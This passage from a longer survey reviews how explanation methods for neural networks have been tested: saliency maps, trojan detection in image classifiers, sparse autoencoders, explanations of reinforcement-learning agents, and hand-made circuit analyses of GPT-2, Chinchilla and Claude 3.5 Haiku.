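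The check took far more computation than any of the maps. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of the methods and also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They needed 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran a smaller version with eight methods, five levels and three repetitions. Even those 120 trainings were too many for ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 to limit computation. Both confirmed that Integrated Gradients did poorly; in the 2021 test, networks kept their full accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Both found that GradCAM did well, although it takes only a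 single gradient calculation.

These rankings may partly reflect the shape of the maps. The 2021 paper suggests that smooth maps may have had an advantage, and smoothing the output of its own method raised that method's score to GradCAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in both this test and a successor, ROAD. A likely reason is that a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing region. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects. A more basic limitation, which they also acknowledged, is that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain.

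### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

In these tests the experimenter knows what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a spurious signal (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the images of one class. They counted a network as contaminated if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as clean if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

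The table gives their results for the tag in hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age. The scores measure how similar two maps look. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated network's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
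| Clean network's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Contaminated and clean networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlight the tag when the network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation does so best, even though it failed the randomisation tests. But all four also highlight the tag, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it, so an engineer who sees the tag highlighted cannot safely conclude that the network is using it.

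The bottom row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not reveal the fault. This follows directly for Guided Backpropagation, because the two networks' maps are nearly the same. The other methods' maps are only weakly similar, so contamination did change them. But the engineer would need a clean network to see the difference, and the difference would not point to a tag that isn't in the image. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from contaminated and clean networks, argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

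None of the four methods detected the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it. TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies, gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but it also missed the blur. In an accompanying study, 200 people rated the networks, and those who hadn't been warned did not conclusively reject the contaminated ones with any of the methods.

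### Planted trojans

A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training images, about 1 in 3,000 for most triggers. A smiley-face sticker made the network label an image "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Other triggers changed the texture of the whole image or were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network choose the label "cicada".

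Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a sticker and measured how well each map matched the sticker's position. Only occlusion, a perturbation method that hides one region at a time, consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and sampled Shapley values beat it slightly on average. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling all need many runs of the network for each image, but only occlusion gained much from the extra computation. The poor results for most methods agree with earlier debugging tests, although, as far as Casper and colleagues know, none of those tests included occlusion.

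Attribution can't find a trigger that appears in none of the user's images. Feature synthesis might, because it generates images that push the network towards a chosen answer. If it works, the images generated for "cicada" should look like forks. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right trigger more than 50% of the time. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine methods together and did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods revealed the texture triggers.

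This check needed 1,000 participants. Casper and colleagues tried to replace them with CLIP, a network that matches images with text, but it was less accurate than people.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside a large language model, so researchers often test sparse autoencoders indirectly, by measuring whether the autoencoders' features make practical tasks easier. If those features are the concepts the model uses, they should help with such tasks.

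Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline came from a front page. For each task, they trained a simple probe on the autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 features. They also trained probes on the model's original activations, using five standard methods. To avoid choosing winners in hindsight, they selected the probe that did best on validation data for each task, as a practitioner might. They then compared results on new data with and without autoencoder probes among the options.

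With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, where a ready-made set of concepts might make up for poor data. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets with very unequal numbers of the two answers, and sets with up to half the labels scrambled. Autoencoder probes performed best on some tasks but gave no average gain. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, they often did worse than ordinary probes. Readable features also helped expose faulty labels and misleading patterns in the datasets, but simpler methods could find those too. Google DeepMind published further negative results on practical tasks in March 2025.

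Features can also be used for steering, which means fixing a feature at a high value while the model writes so that the text turns towards a concept such as baseball. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) has a language model rate each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Autoencoders did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any other method.

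Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features scored too low in the original comparison because of their labels, which language models had written. They instead matched features with the tags that people give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the strength of steering for each feature. Steering then performed about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, on several forums, though prompting still did better. For most forums, the whole experiment runs within 24 hours on a single machine with H100 processors, but it needs a large body of text that people have already labelled.

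The result shows that some features steer well, but a user with a particular concept in mind needs a good feature for that concept, and keeping only the best 50 matches leaves out the concepts that have none. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the benchmark's automatic judge gave some texts a 0 for a concept they plainly included, so the judge needs checking as well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features drawn from a known list of 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally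 common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, although the right design can find them under favourable conditions.

The next test used real language models, where the true features are unknown, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to random starting values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe their features. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. Such scores evidently can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

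The baselines learn too, so trained autoencoders may still find something. In the version with loosely constrained directions, each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start. A direction at that limit has a learned component 0.6 times its length, which may be enough to represent something real. Each autoencoder or baseline took about 12 hours to train on an A100 processor, so comparing one autoencoder with all three baselines takes about two days.

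### Who has to do the checking

Rejecting an explanation method can take very little work. If a method's map stays the same after the network's weights are randomised, there is good reason to suspect the method, and this test requires no training. Showing that a method works requires retraining, human participants or data with known answers. By contrast, a gradient map takes a fraction of a second to produce and may look just as convincing if it is wrong.

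A research group can do this work once and publish the results, so a developer need not repeat 2,700 trainings. But the results carry over only partly to new networks and data. In Hooker and colleagues' tests, the best variants for bird photographs were built on Guided Backpropagation, while the best for ImageNet and food photographs were built on plain gradients. A developer can check a single map by hiding the highlighted region, but this brings back the problem of unfamiliar images.

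### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and Adebayo and colleagues kept only contaminated networks whose predictions followed the planted signal almost every time. A natural shortcut may have a weaker influence and be mixed with legitimate evidence, so a method that finds planted faults might miss natural ones. Failure to find planted faults seems to be stronger evidence against a method, but Casper and colleagues caution that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey are too narrow a basis for dismissing a tool.

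Researchers also plant only faults they can describe. A natural fault might depend on a combination of textures that has no name, so it would not appear in a list of eight options or a set of Stack Exchange tags.

Even a planted answer is incomplete, because the experimenters know that the smiley-face sticker changes the output but not which part of it the network responds to. If the network responds only to the yellow colour, a map that leaves out the eyes and mouth is more faithful than one that covers the whole sticker, but it gets a lower score. The artificial data for autoencoders are based on the assumption that activations are sums of fixed directions which appear independently of one another. If language models store some concepts in another way, recovery rates on such data may be a poor guide to what autoencoders find in those models.

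Better evidence would come from previously unknown faults that a method revealed in an ordinary network. Casper and colleagues found comparatively few such cases.

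## Tests of explanation methods on reinforcement learners

To test explanation methods on agents, researchers can plant faults in the agents, as they do in image classifiers, or edit the game. If they think an agent is aiming at a gap in a wall, they can move the gap and see whether its play changes to match. Few published claims about agents have been tested this way.

### Saliency maps of Atari agents

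Greydanus and colleagues used blurring to produce two maps for each frame, one based on the agent's raw action scores and the other on the change in its value estimate, ½(V − V′)². They applied both to agents that beat human scores at Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut. They encoded a strong agent's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame and trained new agents to predict the strong agent's moves. Control agents received random hints. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The method's maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games, so the method can reveal a strong shortcut that is visible on the screen.

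They also drew conclusions about behaviour they had not planted. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. As the agent prepared this shot, the policy map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works against one predictable opponent. But an agent that tracks the ball mainly through its memory, which blurring leaves unchanged, might produce the same map. Changing the ball's speed or the opponent's behaviour would help distinguish the two explanations.

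The formula for the policy map is also flawed because it counts changes in all the action scores, even those that do not affect the choice. The agent converts its raw scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding 1 to every score does not change the probabilities. In a game with six actions, the formula would still give that change a saliency of ½ × 6 = 3.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a related problem when they randomised the weights of agents layer by layer. The output layer has the most direct influence on the action, but randomising it changed the saliency maps made by blurring relatively little. The maps became much more sensitive to that layer when the saliency formula used only the score of the chosen action. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any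 difference.

They then tested whether the highlighted pixels matter to the agent. Starting with a fully hidden frame, they uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient, and recorded the agent's output for the action it had originally chosen. If the map is good, uncovering pixels in this order should restore the output quickly and so give a large area under the curve. They measured both the estimated value of the situation and the advantage of the chosen action over the others. They hid pixels with either black or random values.

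The table shows average areas for 1,000 Pac-Man frames. SARFA, a method designed for agents, looks for changes that affect the chosen action specifically.

| Output measured, and how the test hid pixels | Occlusion, black patches | Occlusion, grey patches | Blurring | SARFA, black patches | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Value, random | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
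| Advantage, black | 1.23 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches did far better than a random map when the test also hid pixels with black, and worse when it didn't. Grey patches reversed the result. No method did well in every version of the test. A developer using such a map therefore has to decide which output it should explain and what kind of missing information is relevant, and the right answers may differ between games.

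Making the maps takes a moderate amount of computation. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept only those that needed three seconds or less per map on a single graphics card. At three seconds each, maps for a 2,000-frame episode would take 100 minutes.

### Testing what people infer from the maps

Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the agent is sensitive to changes, but people usually want to know what it is trying to do. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims gave a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

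Two of the three experiments tested claims about an agent by changing the game, and both results supported the original claims. Maps had suggested that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so the experimenters added a pellet next to its usual path. The agent went past without collecting it. A Space Invaders agent seemed to rely on shooting from the far left. After the experimenters inverted the alien formation, it kept shooting from there and failed.

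Atrey and colleagues ran three tests of claims they had formed themselves by watching saliency maps. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They compared maps based on gradients, blurring and the removal of whole objects.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, which are gaps through the wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a tunnel can bounce along the top and destroy many bricks. The maps highlighted the tunnel strongly. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim by moving the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel, but its strength depended heavily on where the tunnel was. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.

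The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues kept the displayed score fixed, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to normal. Across the different maps and changes, correlations between the effect on reward and the effect on saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29.

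The third claim was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies. In maps made by removing objects, an enemy's saliency had almost no relationship to its distance from the agent. Maps made by blurring supported the claim slightly during normal play, since all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were closer (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 with distance). When the experimenters changed the enemies' positions, only one of the five still showed a detectable relationship, and it was weak.

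The tests supported none of the three claims in its original form, but the maps were not always wrong. Changing the displayed score did harm the agent's play, so the maps correctly highlighted it, though they didn't show how the agent used it. Similarly, an agent that always digs in the same place may have learned nothing about tunnels elsewhere. A map that changes when the tunnel moves could then be accurate, and the error would lie in the general claim people based on it.

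Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. This limits how much work an easily produced map can save, because each hypothesis needs its own experiment and someone has to work out which change to the game would refute it.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

If a surrogate decision tree picks the same action as the network 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of matching the network for 200 steps in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one wrong move can take the tree into situations where it hasn't learned to copy the network, and it is more likely to go wrong again there.

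VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, deals with this by training the tree on situations that the tree itself gets into:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Draw a sample of the recorded states, choosing each state s in proportion to the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).
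4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Run the tree, add the states it reaches to the record, and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

V(s) is the future reward if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the future reward if the first action is a and the network acts after that. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action first. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. While the pole is upright, the expected reward might be 100 after the network's own choice and 99 after the worst one, which gives a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, the figures might be 80 and 5, which gives a weight of 75. The second state then appears in the sample 75 times as often, so more of the tree's limited size goes towards choosing the right action there.

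DAgger, an earlier method, uses the same loop without the weights. It is guaranteed to lose at most about uTε in reward over T steps, where ε is the training error and u is the most reward a single mistake can lose. If one mistake can lose all later reward, u grows with T, and the limit grows with T². Bastani and colleagues prove a limit of about Tε for a version with weights, where ε already accounts for the reward that mistakes lose. The proof does not cover VIPER, because fitting a decision tree doesn't meet the proof's mathematical conditions.

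They also show that agreement with the network can be a misleading measure. In a game they constructed, one policy earns nothing, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the network shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Another policy earns almost the maximum while disagreeing on a substantial share of steps.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, and pole balancing. On each task, it produced a tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes that achieved a perfect score. The trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. For the simplified Pong, a program could check the tree from every starting position in a specified range, which is much harder to do for a network. The program found one position from which the tree would lose, and lengthening the paddle slightly removed the fault.

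These trees received positions and speeds as inputs, not pixels, so somebody had already described the game in meaningful terms. VIPER also needs the network's Q-values or action probabilities and an environment in which to run the tree. It was designed to produce trees that a computer could verify, and a tree of several hundred nodes may still be too large for a person to understand as a whole, although each decision follows a single path.

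Other work suggests that these methods will do less well on harder tasks. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree copied from a network performs poorly when no tree approximates that network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't perform as well as the best trees of the same size.

A perfect score also doesn't show that the tree explains the network, since two policies can win at Pong with different moves. If the network stays in control, the tree's account of any particular move may therefore be wrong. This doesn't matter when a developer uses the tree to control the system, because the tree is then an exact account of what the system does.

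Some surrogates leave part of the decision unexplained. Lee (2019), in *Complementary Reinforcement Learning Towards Explainable Agents*, built a rule-based agent for landing a simulated spacecraft. It keeps a list of changes in position and speed that led to high rewards, and looks for a plan of up to ten steps that produces one of them. Over 1,000 test runs, it scored about as well as the network it learned from. The rules explain why the agent prefers one plan to another. But the network still proposes every action in every plan, and the rules don't explain why it proposes them.

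### Explaining how an episode ended

Saliency maps and trees explain single actions, but a developer may want to know which moves lost the game. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding the time steps that matter most to the final reward. The method needs only a record of states, actions and final rewards, without access to the network.

EDGE trains a second model to predict the final reward from the record. A recurrent network first summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each step's summary into a number, taking into account similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The model predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, y = w₁f₁ + … + w_T f_T, and the weights indicate which steps are important.

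For N episodes of T steps, the exact calculation takes time proportional to (NT)³. With 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, (NT)³ is 6.4 × 10¹⁶. EDGE instead uses a much smaller set of M representative points, which reduces the most time-consuming part to M³. With 1,000 points, M³ would be 10⁹. Guo and colleagues report that training takes only slightly longer than for existing methods.

One test of explanation methods replayed an episode up to the stretch that a method had marked as important, substituted random actions there, and let the agent finish the game. A good explanation should find a short stretch that makes a large difference to the reward. The method EDGE did best on Pong and on two contests between simulated bodies, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

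In another test, researchers forced agents to act randomly at the 30 steps that each method rated most important across many episodes. Random actions at the steps EDGE chose reduced the agent's win rate in Pong by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 for four other methods. In the other two games, the reductions were 35 and 43 points, and the best alternative came within about two points of EDGE. These comparisons don't show how much 30 random actions at arbitrary steps would reduce the win rate.

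Repairing an agent was harder than breaking it. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at the critical steps, and stored any actions that led to a win in a table for the agent to consult. When EDGE identified the critical steps, this raised win rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

The basic version of EDGE assigns the same weight to a given step, such as the fiftieth, in every episode. This makes sense in games that start in much the same way and last about as long each time, but the weights would mean little for an agent whose fiftieth step might come in completely different circumstances.

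Shapley values can also explain an agent's returns by dividing them among the things it observes. The "winnings" of a set of observations are then the average return the agent earns when it has only those observations. This explanation can differ sharply from an explanation of a single action. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and goes left if a lamp is on and right if it is off. The lamp gets all the credit for the choice of side but none for the return.

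The exact calculation is even slower than for a classifier, because each set of observations needs many episodes instead of one evaluation. With 8 inputs there are 256 sets, so at 100 episodes per set the calculation would take 25,600 episodes. These scores, too, depend on how absent inputs are handled.

### Counterfactual explanations for a bike-sharing system

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of finding such explanations for an agent that moves bikes between docking stations. The simulation is modelled on New York's bike-sharing system but has only five stations. The agent observes 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather, and decides where to take bikes from,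 where to send them and how many to move.

GANterfactual-RL trains a network on 500,000 recorded examples to turn one situation into another that calls for a different action. The three versions of RACCER search the simulation for situations the agent could reach, or could have reached if it had acted differently earlier. The results come from 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

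| Method | Training time | Time per explanation | Plausible situations | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 seconds | 0.0007 seconds | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | none | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance, searching forwards | none | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind, changing the past | none | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

Including training, GANterfactual-RL takes less time than RACCER-Advance once it has produced about 1,400 explanations. But nearly a fifth of the situations it generates are impossible, for example because a station holds more bikes than it has room for. RACCER avoids this by using only situations from the simulation, but it requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state, an ability Gajcin and colleagues had to add.

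It is easy to check whether a counterfactual changes the agent's action by running the agent on the new situation, but the counterfactual may still explain little. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and the result doesn't show which of them changed the action. The comparison also accepted any different action, so moving nine bikes instead of ten would count. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help anyone.

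### What carries over from games

Of these test environments, only the bike-sharing simulation is not a game or a standard control exercise, and it is very small. VIPER's perfect scores come from pole balancing and two forms of Pong, and Lee's result comes from a single landing task. All the environments are simulations that researchers can restart and run thousands of times. A company can't reset a city's traffic to an earlier state to find out what its agent would have done. Atrey and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes edit the images an agent receives instead of the underlying game, but this takes more work.

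Memory is another obstacle. Atrey and colleagues tested agents without recurrent memory, and warn that repeated changes to the game would not work well on agents that have it, because earlier changes could affect later behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the importance of memory by reducing their agents' memory values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledge that the agents might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the effect may not be specific to memory.

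## Case reports of taking networks apart by hand

Circuit analysis, unlike saliency maps and surrogates, examines the computation inside a network. Most evidence about how much skilled work this takes comes from reports by the people who did it. Three of these reports cover language models of very different sizes.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and researchers say a head "attends to" the tokens it copies from. Feed-forward layers process the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input.

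### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, analysed one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights and 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". A simple rule would produce this answer: list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's raw score from the right name's. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

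Wang and colleagues next paired each sentence with one that lacks the information the task needs. The second sentence kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They ran the model on both sentences, copied one head's output from the second run into the first, and recorded how much Mary's lead changed. Because a head can also affect the answer through other heads, they isolated its direct effect by letting the copied value reach the output only by routes that bypass all other heads. They call this technique path patching.

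This picked out a few heads in the last layers. Three increased Mary's lead and two reduced it. The three helpful heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three helpful heads name movers.

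They then worked backwards to find the heads that make the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and the heads that those depend on. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Use that record to signal that "John" is a repeat |
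| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| Inhibition heads | The last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Reduce the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are switched off |

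Further patching showed that the induction and duplicate-token heads pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it was. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different, Mary's lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

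### Checking the circuit

To check the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with random names. The circuit alone kept 87% of Mary's lead. But a good score on this test doesn't show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. They discovered the backup name movers when they switched off all the name movers in the full model and the lead fell by only 5%, because these other heads began to do the same job.

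They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares what is left. If the circuit is complete, both should lose about the same amount. The 26 heads can be combined into about 67 million sets, so they could test only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the sets that caused the largest mismatch, they found a mismatch of 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead.

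A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model's normal performance. Its lead differed from the model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But it matched the model much less closely than the 26-head circuit did when random sets or whole groups of heads were removed from both circuit and model, so someone who measured only normal performance would have chosen the less complete explanation.

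The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model detects repeated names, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning John again instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

Wang and colleagues also left the role of the feed-forward layers after the first one for later work, although the model cannot do the task when all of these layers are removed. They skipped some checks on the induction and duplicate-token heads for lack of time. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found that some of the heads that directly affected its output did not attend to the two names, so the account may not hold even for other models in the same family.

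The task still serves as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with GPT-2 small, partly because researchers can compare new findings with the known circuit.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. A version with 7 billion weights scored 26%, about what guessing would give, while the largest version scored 68%. They examined only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the matching letter, not how it knows which answer is right, and they used questions from six subjects in which it did particularly well.

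Each component adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can estimate every component's direct contribution to the right letter from a single run. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of those 45 into a run on another question largely reproduced the model's accuracy on the original question.

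The team then looked at where the 32 attention heads among them attended. Some attended mostly to one fixed letter and some to all four letters about equally. Others, the correct-letter heads, attended to whichever letter was right and raised its score. A head determines where to attend by comparing the query, a list of numbers computed at the current token, with the key, a similar list computed at each earlier token. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions.

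They summarised the heads' operation in a few lines of pseudocode. The head identifies the position of the right answer in the list, finds the label at that position and raises that label's score. If this is correct, the choice of labels shouldn't matter. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to A, B, C and D. A test with the labels 1 to 4 was uninformative because Chinchilla itself did badly on it.

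Some results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the team patched them and let the change pass through the rest of the model. Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". They call the manual identification of components "very labor intensive" and recommend automating it as far as possible.

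The work also needed engineering. For models such as GPT-2, researchers can use TransformerLens, an open-source library that, as Sawant and Krejčí explain, lets them store and replace internal values while the model runs. For Chinchilla, two team members wrote software for small models, a third redesigned it extensively for large ones, and other DeepMind staff helped connect it to the company's models. One person did most of the experiments. The report names seven authors and a programme manager but not the hours they worked.

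### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight commercial model of Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. They analyzed the model in terms of features instead of whole heads and layers. To do this, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers using a few active features at a time. Substituting it for those layers gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret than the original but only approximates it.

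*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. For a given prompt, the software adds an error node wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's, so that the two produce exactly the same output. It then computes how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer. The resulting attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the influence on the output, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. A researcher labels each feature after reading examples of text that activate it, and groups features with similar meanings by hand.

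One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or computed it in two steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it output words that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

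This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for Texas. The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had chosen the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line of verse that ends with it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

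The interventions test the graphs only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. The graphs' predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse further on.

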